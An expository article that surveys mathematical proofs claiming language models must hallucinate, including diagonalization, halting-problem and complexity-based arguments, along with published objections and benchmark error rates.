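# Proofs that language models must hallucinate, and the objections to them

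## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model gives as if it were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

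Since 2024, researchers have argued over whether anyone could build a language model that never hallucinates. In the much-cited *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued that nobody can. They proved several theorems about models as mathematical objects and concluded that no choice of design, training data or prompt will eliminate hallucination from real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) lists the claim of inevitability as a misconception and says that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain."

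These claims mostly don't contradict each other, although they appear to. *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a Georgia Tech news article of November 2026, quotes Santosh Vempala, a Georgia Tech co-author of the research behind OpenAI's statement, as saying that "hallucinations are inevitable" because models learn from limited data and will sometimes have to guess. Since the same research team is behind both statements, "inevitable" probably has more than one meaning.

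### The terms

The proofs start by throwing most of the machine away. Xu and colleagues ignore how a model works inside and treat it as a function, a rule that assigns one output to each input. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give an example:

h("What is language?") = "A system of communication."

Real chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suzuki and colleagues leave out this randomness, reasoning that if the aim is to avoid errors, a model may as well always give an answer known to be good.

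A ground-truth function assigns the correct answer to every possible question (for example, "Fish" to "Is a shark a fish or a mammal?"). Xu and colleagues say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the correct answer on at least one question. For questions with several correct answers, Suzuki and colleagues use an acceptable-answer set, which contains every answer that counts as correct. Neither definition requires the wrong answer to be plausible or confident. Taken literally, Xu and colleagues' definition counts even "I don't know" as an error wherever the ground truth is something else, although they treat refusals more leniently when they discuss what their theorems mean. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, uses a narrower definition that counts only a wrong Yes or a wrong No.

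A function is computable if some program can calculate its value for every input in finitely many steps. Addition is computable because a program can take any two numbers, such as 3 and 8, and return their sum. The function that determines whether any given program will ever stop is not computable, as Alan Turing showed in the 1930s. A language model that always finishes its reply and uses no randomness is computable whatever its architecture, so a theorem about computable functions can cover models that nobody has built yet.

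A set is computably enumerable if some program can list its members one after another. The programs that eventually stop form such a set, because we can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and write down each one when it stops. Every program that stops is eventually listed, but one that isn't on the list yet may still stop later, so we can't use the list to identify the programs that never stop. Xu and colleagues prove their first theorems for any computably enumerable set of models. They argue that all present-day models belong to one such set, because the models' running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

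A worst-case result is a theorem about what happens under the least favourable truth or input, regardless of how likely it is. For example, a thief who tries the codes of a four-digit lock in order, starting from 0000, needs 10,000 attempts in the worst case, but only four if the code is 0003.

A query distribution describes how likely a system is to receive each possible question. For example, one in twenty messages to a bank's chatbot might ask about opening hours, and almost none about prime numbers. Suzuki and colleagues define the hallucination probability as the chance that a question drawn from this distribution gets an unacceptable answer.

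Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. OpenAI uses the example of a birthday that the model has not learned. A guess of 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" cannot be false. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, includes a model that answers "I don't know" to everything among the models that never hallucinate. Any promise of zero errors therefore needs to be accompanied by the system's coverage, which is the share or set of questions to which it gives a definite answer.

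### Three readings of "inevitable"

People who call hallucination inevitable may mean any of the following:

- (a) For every model there is some possible truth on which it errs.
- (b) Given the truth as it actually is, every model errs somewhere.
- (c) The models people use err at a rate that matters.

Reading (a) is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the only question in the world is how a certain coin landed, and there are two models:

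- Model A always answers "heads", so there is a truth on which it errs: tails.
- Model B always answers "tails", so there is a truth on which it errs: heads.

For every model there is a truth it gets wrong, but there is no single truth that all models get wrong. If one model says a coin landed heads and another says tails, one of them is right however it landed. The order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" therefore changes the claim.

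In the most general theorem of Xu and colleagues, the ground-truth function differs from model to model, as they note in a footnote. Each of these functions is computable, so some program calculates it, and that program, counted as a model, makes no errors on it.

Suzuki and colleagues proved a version with the quantifiers reversed, in which a single truth makes every model err on infinitely many questions. No program can answer every question acceptably under that truth, because such a program would be a model that does not err. This result still does not establish reading (b), because a truth that exists as a mathematical object need not resemble the truth about sharks and birthdays.

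Proving (b) requires showing that the actual truth contains a part like this, and mathematics has one. Whether a given program ever stops is a matter of fact, but no program can settle every case. Imamura notes that a computable system that must answer Yes or No to all such questions therefore gets at least one wrong. A system that may abstain can avoid error altogether, but it has to leave some questions unanswered. So (b) holds for forced answers about undecidable mathematics, meaning yes-or-no questions that no single program can answer correctly in every case. This alone does not show that (b) holds for the questions people usually ask chatbots.

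Reading (c) is the one most users have reason to care about, and it does not follow from (a) or (b), because a model can err on infinitely many questions and still rarely err in use. Suppose the questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and question n comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ. If a model answers the first 20 questions correctly and all later ones incorrectly, a user will see an error about once in a million queries. Suzuki and colleagues use an example of this type to explain how their worst-case theorem is compatible with a hallucination probability near zero. The probabilities of real queries may not fall off this quickly.

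Nor does a high error rate need an impossibility theorem behind it. OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Both models are computable functions, so the theorems about computable functions apply equally to both and cannot explain the gap. Nearly all of the gap comes from abstention. Larger models of late 2025 also erred often on the same test. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives four models' share of right answers and that share minus the share of wrong answers. Subtracting the second score from the first gives error rates of about 28% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 44% for OpenAI's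 GPT-5 and 47% for xAI's Grok 4. These figures are only loosely relevant to reading (c) because a test is not a sample of what users ask.

Vempala's "inevitable" refers to the rate of errors in calibrated base models. A base model has been through only pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection. Pretraining tends to leave a model calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in the training text. For calibrated models, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate on arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can undo the calibration, and the minimum then no longer applies, which is why Kalai and colleagues can conclude in the same paper that hallucinations are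 inevitable "only for base models". Read this way, Vempala's remark and OpenAI's denial are compatible. OpenAI's disagreement with Xu and colleagues is harder to resolve, because their conclusion covers all real models, including those that have had further training.

### The dispute from 2024 to 2026

- January 2024: Xu and colleagues publish their theorems. In the same year Kalai and Vempala prove a first version of the minimum error rate for calibrated models, and Banerjee and colleagues argue from Turing's result on stopping programs that people will have to live with hallucinations.
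- February 2025: Suzuki and colleagues accept the worst-case theorem and deny that it explains any practical failure.
- June 2025: *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) adds another impossibility theorem, this time about the process by which a model arrives at its answer.
- September 2025: OpenAI and Kalai and colleagues reply that a model able to abstain need not hallucinate.
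- April 2026: Imamura restates the limit as one on coverage. *Nature* publishes the journal article by Kalai and colleagues, who blame training objectives and the scoring of tests and reject the idea of a defect inherent in language models.
- July 2026: *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) sorts learning problems by how often a learner has to err.
- November 2026: Vempala calls hallucinations inevitable again, in the statistical sense.

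### What each kind of evidence can establish

Worst-case proofs can show that no system of a given description, present or future, is right about everything. They don't give error rates, as Imamura explicitly states for the coverage theorem.

Learning theory studies what a learner can work out from examples alone, given unlimited time. It can distinguish between different situations in which errors are called "inevitable". *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* describes a learning problem on which every learner must keep making errors forever, although some learner can make the share of errors approach zero. On another problem in the paper, no learner can guarantee a share below 100%.

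Probability theory can give a lower or upper bound on the error rate, given assumptions about the query distribution and the training data. These assumptions matter as much as the result. For instance, Suzuki and colleagues show that the hallucination probability can be made arbitrarily close to zero, but they assume error-free training examples, in a quantity that they admit can be huge.

Conceptual argument is needed to judge whether a formal definition captures what people mean by hallucination, and whether a theorem applies specifically to language models or to every reasoner, including humans.

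Experiments can show how often a particular model errs on particular questions, but not whether every future model must err.

Legal and policy documents show what regulators and judges consider unavoidable and what they therefore demand of developers and users. These documents are evidence of the claim's influence, but a court's repeating the claim does not strengthen the proof.

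## Diagonalization proofs that every computable model errs somewhere

Xu and colleagues prove their theorems in a "formal world" that contains only questions and their correct answers. They put all finite strings of text in a fixed order, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Any string can be a question or an answer. The ground-truth function f gives each question exactly one correct answer, and the formal world of f is the set of all pairs (s, f(s)).

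A model h is trained on these pairs in order, and h[i] is its state after i pairs. So h[0] is the untrained model, and h[3] has been trained on the correct answers to s₀, s₁ and s₂. Each state must answer every question in finitely many steps. The only other requirement is that training be computable, meaning that some program can work out the resulting state from the model and its examples.

These conditions are much more favorable than those of real training. Every example is correct, the supply never runs out, and training can last for any finite time. Xu and colleagues infer that models that fail here will also fail in the real world. That inference depends on how well a formal world represents the real one.

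Their Definition 4 then fixes what counts as failure:

h hallucinates with respect to f if, for every i, there is a question s such that h[i](s) ≠ f(s).

The definition is lenient in one respect, because a single flawless state clears a model of hallucination, however many bad states came before it. Xu and colleagues give the example of truths in which the answer to all but finitely many questions is "0". A model can repeat the answers it has read and give "0" for everything else. If the last exception is question 5,000, the model is flawless once it has read that question and its answer, although it may have made thousands of errors by then and nothing in the data shows that the exceptions are over. The definition is very strict in another respect, because a state that gets one question wrong out of infinitely many counts the same as a state that gets them all wrong.

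Xu and colleagues prove that no model trained by a fixed procedure reaches a flawless state for every possible f.

### One truth for a whole list of models

Theorem 1 shows that for any computably enumerable set of models, there is a computable function f with respect to which every model in the set hallucinates.

The proof uses diagonalization, which builds an object that differs from the first item in a list at the first place, from the second item at the second place, and so on. Here the items are trained states and the places are questions.

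So all the states have to go into one list. There may be infinitely many models, each with infinitely many states, and anyone who listed all the states of model 0 first would never get to model 1. Xu and colleagues use a numbering that goes back to Cantor and gives state j of model i the number

k = (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j.

State 2 of model 1, for example, becomes number 3 × 4/2 + 2 = 8. The first few numbers look like this:

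| | Untrained | After 1 example | After 2 examples | After 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Model 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 18 |

Every state of every model gets exactly one number.

The proof then defines the correct answers, using a rule that turns any answer into a different one. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing each string with the next one in the order, but a rule with two fixed answers is easier to follow: "Fish" becomes "Mammal", and any other answer becomes "Fish". The correct answer to question k is defined as the result of applying this rule to state k's answer to question k.

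Here is how that goes for the first four states and four invented questions. The bold answers are the ones the rule changes.

| | Question 0: Is a shark a fish or a mammal? | Question 1: What is 2 + 3? | Question 2: What is the capital of France? | Question 3: Which planet is nearest the Sun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 (model 0, untrained) | **Fish** | 5 | Paris | Venus |
| State 1 (model 1, untrained) | Mammal | **5** | Rome | Mercury |
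| State 2 (model 0, after 1 example) | Mammal | 5 | **Paris** | Venus |
| State 3 (model 2, untrained) | Fish | 6 | Paris | **Mercury** |
| Truth f | Mammal | Fish | Fish | Fish |

State 0 is wrong about sharks. Model 0 then trains on the correct answer, "Mammal", and in state 2 it gets the shark question right but is wrong about France. After three examples, model 0 is state 9 in the list, and it will be wrong on question 9. Training corrects earlier errors, but by construction each new state is wrong on a later question.

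The definition of f isn't circular, even though the models train on f and f depends on the trained models' answers. State k has trained on at most k examples, so f(k) depends only on earlier values of f. For example, to find the correct answer to question 8, a program works out that state 8 is model 1 after two examples. It then computes f for questions 0 and 1, trains model 1 on those two pairs, runs it on question 8 and changes the answer. Every step finishes, so f is computable.

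In this world the capital of France is "Fish". The theorem allows this because it requires only that some program can calculate f, not that f resemble anything true.

The proof so far leaves out the randomness in how chatbots choose their words. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) restates it for models that assign a probability to each possible answer. The new proof takes the i-th model's most likely answer to question i and defines every other string as acceptable. The model is then wrong at least as often as it gives that answer. For example, a model that answers "5" to the sum above 99 times in 100 is wrong 99 times in 100.

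That guarantee can be very weak, though. Shi and colleagues show that the probability of error is at least one divided by the number of possible answers. With a million equally likely answers, the guaranteed error rate is one in a million, and with infinitely many possible answers, it is zero.

### From one error to infinitely many

Theorem 2 strengthens the earlier result, which guarantees only one error per state. For any computably enumerable set of models, there is a computable function f on which every state of every model errs infinitely often.

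The proof changes only slightly. At question k, the correct answer must now differ from the answers of all the states from 0 to k, not only state k's. This excludes at most k + 1 strings out of infinitely many, so a suitable answer always exists. State 8, for example, is then wrong on question 8 and every later one, so it can be right on at most eight questions.

This depends on having enough possible answers. If the only answers are Yes and No, and state 0 outputs Yes while state 1 outputs No, no answer differs from both. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, try to prove the theorem by flipping one model's answer at each question, which would work even with two possible answers. But their formula chooses the model for question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k. Each model's answer is therefore flipped once,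 so the proof as written gives only one error per model.

The theorem still holds, because the schedule is easy to repair. The proof can take the models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on, each time making the correct answer differ from the chosen model's answer. Every model then comes up infinitely often. Under this schedule, the first 5,050 questions contain only 100 on which model 0 is sure to err, about 2%, and the share keeps falling. In Xu and colleagues' version, state 0 is wrong about everything, but both results count as "infinitely many errors".

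### One model at a time

Theorems 1 and 2 cannot cover all computable models at once, because no program can list them all, even though each model has a finite program of its own. If a program could list them, the construction would yield a computable f. A model that ignores its training and calculates f would then be computable, so it would be on the list and would have to differ from itself on some question. Mohsin and colleagues mistakenly call an enumeration of all computable language models computable. Their first theorem still holds, since it concerns only computably enumerable sets.

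Xu and colleagues get around the obstacle by considering one model at a time. A set with one member is computably enumerable, so the first two theorems apply to it. This gives Theorem 3: for every computable model, there is a computable f on which all its states err, and one on which all its states err infinitely often. The function f can be very simple. For example, if a model answers "Fish" to everything, f can be the function that always gives "Mammal" as the correct answer.

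Theorem 4 gives a more natural-looking case. Its truths are orderings, such as a ranking of films or the dates of events, in which any two different items have a definite order and the order is consistent. For every computable model there is a computable ordering that it gets wrong after every round of training. Xu and colleagues build the ordering against the model's own answers:

1. Ask the untrained model whether s₁ comes before s₀. If it says yes, put s₀ first. If it says no, put s₁ first.
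2. Train the model on the order of s₀ and s₁. Then ask whether s₃ comes before s₂. Put both after the two earlier items, in whichever order makes the answer wrong.
3. Train the model on every comparison among these four items, ask about s₅ and s₄, and carry on in the same way.

For a model that always outputs no, the construction produces the ordering s₁, s₀, s₃, s₂, s₅, s₄ and so on, and the model is wrong every time. Another model might detect after two rounds that the odd-numbered item keeps coming first and switch to yes, but the construction then puts the even-numbered item first, so the model is still wrong. The ordering is computable because any two items can be compared by running the construction until it has placed both.

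The theorem guarantees only one error per round, on the question about the next pair. In this ordering every new pair comes after all the old ones, so the same model could learn to correctly answer every question comparing an old item with a new one.

A companion result in an appendix to the paper concerns whether the ordering as a whole has a first item, like the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, or runs on without end in both directions. Whenever the model outputs "first item", the construction adds one new item below all the others and one above. Whenever it outputs "no beginning", both new items go on top. If the model outputs "first item" infinitely often, new items keep being added at the bottom, so the ordering has no first item and all those answers are wrong. Otherwise, the model outputs "no beginning" in every round from some point on. The bottom then stops changing, so the ordering has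 a first item and those answers are wrong. Either way, the model errs after infinitely many rounds of training, and this time always on the same question.

Xu and colleagues conclude from Theorem 3 that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating (Corollary 1). A model that checks its own answers or reasons step by step before answering is still computable, as is a group of models that vote, so for each there is still an f on which it errs. Mohsin and colleagues make the same point about using a second language model as a checker.

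The corollary concerns whether self-checking can eliminate errors, not how far it can reduce them, and Xu and colleagues accept that prompting helps on particular tasks. They also say that Theorem 3 does not apply to a model with access to an outside database, because such a model receives information about f from outside its training examples. Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem that a model never errs if it copies its answers from an oracle, an idealised device that holds the correct answer to every question. The theorem is true almost by definition, and a search engine is not an oracle, since it can return a false page or nothing useful.

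### Where the argument comes from

The mathematics behind these proofs predates language models. Georg Cantor used the diagonal argument in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of two symbols. Given any such list, he constructed a sequence whose first symbol differs from the first symbol of the first sequence, whose second symbol differs from the second symbol of the second sequence, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so it is missing from the list.

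By 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a diagonal argument to prove that there can be no "universal learning machine", which he took to be the aim of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg (2018) recounts the argument in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper on learning languages from examples opened the formal study of what a learner can identify in the limit. A learner identifies a language in the limit if its answers are correct from some finite moment on, even if it never knows that the moment has come. Xu and colleagues describe their Theorem 3 as similar to a result of Gold's and adapt Theorem 4 from the same paper. They also draw on Barzdiņš and Freivald's *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (1972). "General recursive function" is an older name for a function that some program calculates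 for every input.

The survey *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, by Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks, describes the game these researchers studied. A black box contains a computable function f and outputs its values one by one, f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. The learner sees the values so far and predicts the next. One of the survey's proofs uses a function of 0s and 1s that a given learner predicts incorrectly at every step. The function is built by waiting for each prediction and making the next value the other symbol. For a learner that always predicts a repeat of the last value, starting from 0, this gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever.

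That is already most of Theorem 3, with numbers in place of questions. Xu and colleagues added the definition of hallucination and the claim that it applies to language models. They acknowledge that they reach their result using results from learning theory.

### What the order of the quantifiers leaves open

People who call hallucination inevitable rarely mention a positive theorem from the same literature. Gold proved that if some program can list a set of computable functions, a single learner can identify every function in the set in the limit.

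Freivalds and colleagues give a short proof. After each new value, the learner goes through the list from the top and adopts the first function that agrees with everything seen so far. Suppose the true function is number 7. Each earlier function that differs from it drops out once the learner sees a value where the two disagree. The learner then settles on number 7, or on an earlier function equal to it, and never changes again.

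Barzdiņš and Freivald found a learner that makes surprisingly few errors. It gives every function in the list a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. At each step, it discards the functions that have disagreed with the data and predicts the value with the most remaining weight behind it. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight drops out. The true function never drops out, so the remaining weight cannot fall below that function's weight. If that weight is 1/1,024, the learner can make at most ten errors. With suitable weights, the number of errors on the n-th function is about log₂ n plus some smaller terms. For the millionth function, log₂ n is about 20.

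Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, proved that learners that make this few errors need about 2^(2^(cm)) steps for the m-th prediction, where c is a constant. If c were 1, the tenth prediction would take 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits. Nobody could build such a learner. Like the negative theorems, these are about what is possible in principle.

In an appendix on the limits of what models can do, Xu and colleagues include a version of Gold's theorem: for any computably enumerable set of computable truths, there is a model that reaches a flawless state on each of them. They also prove the converse, that the truths on which a given model can become flawless all fit into one computably enumerable set. This holds because one can list every finite set of training examples, along with the function that the model computes after training on it. Any truth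 that the model can learn completely must appear in that list, since at some stage the trained model equals it.

Together, these results show that one model can learn a collection of truths exactly when some program can list a collection that includes them. Theorem 3 shows only that no program can do this for the set of all computable functions. The truth about any given subject is still within reach, because the program that computes a given f never errs on it. In the worked example, this program was missing from the original list, and it would correctly answer "Fish" to the question about France. If it were added to the list, the construction would produce a new truth on which it errs, but it would still make no errors on the old one.

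Suzuki and colleagues try to remove the dependence on the model. Their Theorem 8 asserts that there is one truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. The proof starts from a list h₁, h₂, h₃, ... of all computable functions from strings to strings. This list already includes every trained state, so the states don't need separate numbering. For question i, the only acceptable answer is the first string in the fixed order that none of h₁ to hᵢ gives as its answer. The model h₅, for example, is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question.

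The earlier argument showed that no program can produce this list, but the list still exists as a mathematical object. To define it, we write down all programs in order and strike out every one that fails to stop on some input, even though no program can do the striking out.

The truth that the construction produces is therefore also uncomputable. A program can store its first million answers, but each computable function is wrong on every question from its own number in the list onwards, so no program answers more than finitely many questions acceptably.

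The theorems differ in what they hold fixed:

| Result | Models covered | Same truth for all of them? | Can a program compute the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 2 | Any computably enumerable set | Yes | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, Theorems 3 and 4 | All computable models, one at a time | No | Yes |
| Suzuki and colleagues, Theorem 8 | All computable models at once | Yes | No |

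Suzuki and colleagues mention two other differences from the earlier proof. One is that theirs avoids the axiom of choice, the set theory principle that allows infinitely many arbitrary choices at once. They say that Xu and colleagues rely on it when they pick, for each question, some string that differs from the models' answers. This seems a small matter of wording, because the strings are already in a fixed order and one can always pick the first one that differs from the models' answers, without using the axiom.

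The other concerns Gold's theorem, and it matters more. Suzuki and colleagues write that learning would be possible if we knew that the truth belonged to some countable set, such as the set of computable functions, but they object that nobody can guarantee this about the real world. (A set is countable if its members can be put in a numbered list, whether or not any program can produce the list.) The objection is fair, but countability is enough for learning only if we allow training procedures that no program could carry out, as Suzuki and colleagues do. Gold's learner has to consult the list, so a computable learner needs a list that a program can produce. No program can list all the computable functions, even though they are countable, and Theorem 3 shows that no computable model learns them all.

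All these constructions define the correct answers after seeing what the models answer. Imamura distinguishes the theorem of Xu and colleagues from the older halting problem argument, where the correct answers were fixed before any language model existed.

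## Proofs from undecidable problems, hard problems and conflicting requirements

The halting problem is to tell whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. A program that counts to 100 stops, but one that searches until it finds an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors will stop only if such a number exists. Turing's proof that no program can solve the problem in every case starts by supposing that some program, H, can. A second program, D, reads the text of any program P and uses H to predict whether P stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H predicts that P will stop, and stops if H predicts that P will run forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

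Shi and colleagues use the halting problem to prove a theorem about language models. Suppose a model, asked whether a program halts, gave the right answer a probability above one half for all but finitely many programs. Then a program could solve the halting problem by looking up the exceptions in a table and using the model for the rest. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, so every model gives the right answer a probability of at most one half on infinitely many halting questions.

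The logic is sound, but two premises are hard to apply to chatbots. One is that error is measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A model that always replies "I don't know" assigns zero probability to both "Halts" and "Doesn't halt", so its error is infinite, as it would be if the model were certain of the wrong answer.

The other premise is that there are infinitely many questions. Real models have a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that they can take in. Even if that maximum is a million tokens, only finitely many prompts fit, so some enormous table contains the right answer to every halting question among them. No general method can fill in such tables for every length, but a theorem about infinitely many inputs doesn't rule out the table for any particular length.

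### From arbitrary programs to a model that always stops

In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024), Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla make the much broader claim that every stage of a model's work, from collecting training data to checking the finished answer, has some chance of producing a hallucination, and that no improvement can reduce that chance to zero. Suzuki and colleagues remark that the proof is essentially another diagonal argument and that the practical meaning of such theorems should be interpreted with care.

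For the central step, which concerns how a model writes its answer, Banerjee and colleagues cite a result that a language model can simulate any program. The title of the cited paper refers to models augmented with memory. They infer that no program can decide, for every model and prompt, whether the model will ever finish its reply. They conclude that a model cannot predict how long its reply will be, and therefore cannot predict what it will write, so it may write anything, including falsehoods.

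This chain of reasoning fails at its first step if the model has a token limit. If the system cuts off every reply at 10,000 tokens, the answer to "Will it stop?" is always yes. Someone could also predict the reply, at least in principle, by running a copy of the model with the same random choices. The halting problem is undecidable for the set of all programs, but for many individual programs, including a model with a token limit, it is easy to determine whether they halt.

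The last step fails even without a limit, because an output whose length can't be predicted may still be predictable in other ways. For example, a program can run another program P one step at a time, print "1" after each step, and stop when P stops. No general method can predict how many 1s such programs will print, but none of them will ever print a 2.

There is a simpler reason to expect a non-zero chance of error. Models normally give every token a probability above zero and pick the next one at random according to those probabilities, so they could produce any text up to the length limit. But this argument doesn't involve halting, and the chance of a particular falsehood might be one in a trillion. The argument also no longer applies if the system always picks the most likely token.

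The arguments about the other stages have their own gaps:

- **Training data.** Any finite data set leaves out some facts, since there are infinitely many true sums alone. To get from this to hallucination, Banerjee and colleagues consider a model that states that there are true facts outside its training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, they still count it as a hallucination, because they hold that nothing in the data can verify a fact from outside the data. By that standard, a model that had learned to add would hallucinate every time it gave a correct sum that it had not seen before.
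- **Retrieval.** They define the retrieval problem as deciding whether a program accepts only the correct string, and try to show that a solution would also decide whether a program accepts a given string, which is undecidable. But a program that accepts both "Paris" and "Rome" does accept "Paris", and a test for "accepts only Paris" returns no. One can repair the proof by first altering the program so that it rejects every other string, a trick that Banerjee and colleagues use later in the paper for another purpose. The repaired theorem is about predicting retrieval, however, and not about doing it. It's easy to write a program that looks up numbers in a phone book of 1,000 names and never returns a wrong one.
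- **Understanding the request.** This proof reuses the retrieval formula, with the intended meaning in place of the correct string, and has the same gap.
- **Fact-checking.** Here they assume an ideal model that answers every prompt perfectly, and argue that no checker can always edit a real model's answer into the ideal one in finitely many steps. But a checker with access to the ideal model could throw the real answer away and copy the ideal one. The proof reaches a contradiction only by replacing the language model with an arbitrary program that may never output anything.

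Banerjee and colleagues also asked chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a five-word sentence, preceded by a note that five words were left, preceded by a note that ten were left, and so on for as long as more notes could be added. The full text would have no beginning, so no finite reply could comply, and none of the chatbots' replies did. Banerjee and colleagues take this as confirming all their assertions. The result seems to show only that an impossible instruction can't be followed, and a model could truthfully reply that the task is impossible.

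### Problems that need too many steps

Other problems are decidable but need more steps than a model takes, and Xu and colleagues list several. As before, they assume that a model takes at most n^k steps on an input of length n, for some fixed k.

| Problem | Task | Why it is out of reach | Assumes P ≠ NP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing strings | Write out every string of length n made from two letters | Needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps | No |
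| Subset sum | Decide whether some of n given integers add up to a given total | NP-complete | Yes |
| Satisfiability | Decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a formula true | NP-complete | Yes |
| Propositional entailment | Decide whether one such formula follows from another | co-NP-complete | Yes |
| Presburger arithmetic | Decide whether one can prove a given statement about whole numbers, addition and order | Needs on the order of 2^(2^(cn)) steps, for some c > 0 | No |
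| First-order entailment | Decide whether one statement follows from another when both may use "for all" and "there is" | Undecidable | No |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in at most n^k steps, where n is the length of the input and k is a constant. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so if P and NP differ, no model with this time limit can fully solve any of them. Co-NP-complete problems are the counterpart in which "no" answers are quick to check. Presburger arithmetic is harder still, and even models that may take about 2ⁿ steps cannot fully solve it.

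A time bound of this type implies failure only on large instances. A model that may take n¹⁰ steps has more than 2ⁿ steps for every n from 2 to 58, and fewer for every n from 59 onward. The bound is also a worst-case result, so many large instances may be easy. For example, if every number in a subset-sum question is even and the target is odd, the answer is no, however long the list.

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, consider a much tighter limit on computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compare every token in the input with every other. For N tokens, each represented by d numbers, this takes about N² × d operations, whatever the tokens mean. Sikka and Sikka measured that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether about renewable energy or a number puzzle.

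Their theorem concerns a prompt of N tokens containing a task of size n, where n is smaller than N. They conclude that if the task needs on the order of n³ steps or more, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem that Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965, which shows that allowing sufficiently more time always makes some additional yes-or-no problems solvable.

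The argument's main weakness is that the theorem sets no minimum size for the task. In a 17-token prompt, n is at most 16, so n³ is at most 4,096, while the measured model has 109 billion operations available. If d is 3,000, n³ can exceed N² × d only when n is above 3,000. The argument concerns only the number of operations, so it doesn't cover cases where a model has enough operations but uses them badly.

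The time-hierarchy theorem also shows only that some problems need the extra time, not that every problem whose usual method takes n³ steps needs it. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers). The textbook method takes about n³ steps, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81.

Sikka and Sikka also argue that one AI agent can't reliably check another's work, because checking is often at least as hard as doing the work. Their best example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which by brute force would mean comparing it with about 6 × 10¹⁶ others. Checking a matrix multiplication, though, is easier than doing it. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds, one of the Latvian learning theorists, showed how to test whether A × B = C by picking a random column r of 0s and 1s, computing A × (B × r) and C × r, and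 seeing whether they agree. For n × n matrices, this takes about n² steps and catches a wrong C at least half the time, so after 20 tests the chance of missing an error is below one in a million.

### Failing to solve is not the same as asserting a falsehood

A model can fail to finish a task without producing a false statement. If asked for all 1,048,576 strings of 20 letters over a two-letter alphabet, it could list ten and state that the rest would take too long. On a subset-sum question, it could answer "yes" only after finding numbers and checking that they add up to the target, and otherwise report that it has found none so far. Xu and colleagues' definition still counts these replies as errors, as it does "I don't know".

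Sikka and Sikka also count answers that are correct by accident as hallucinations, on the grounds that the model did not carry out the task properly. Their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will ever make a false statement.

The hard problems also have little to do with the best-known hallucinations. Stating somebody's birthday takes hardly any computation, and the model either has learned the date or hasn't. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not cover errors on problems within a model's computational limits.

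### What longer reasoning and tools change

N² × d is roughly the amount of computation needed to choose one token. A model that writes 1,000 tokens repeats this work 1,000 times, and reasoning models write long intermediate texts before they answer. Sikka and Sikka doubt that the extra computation helps, for two reasons. The first is that each step is as limited as before. But the steps of an ordinary computer are limited too, and a processor that can only add and multiply pairs of numbers can still multiply large matrices by taking many steps.

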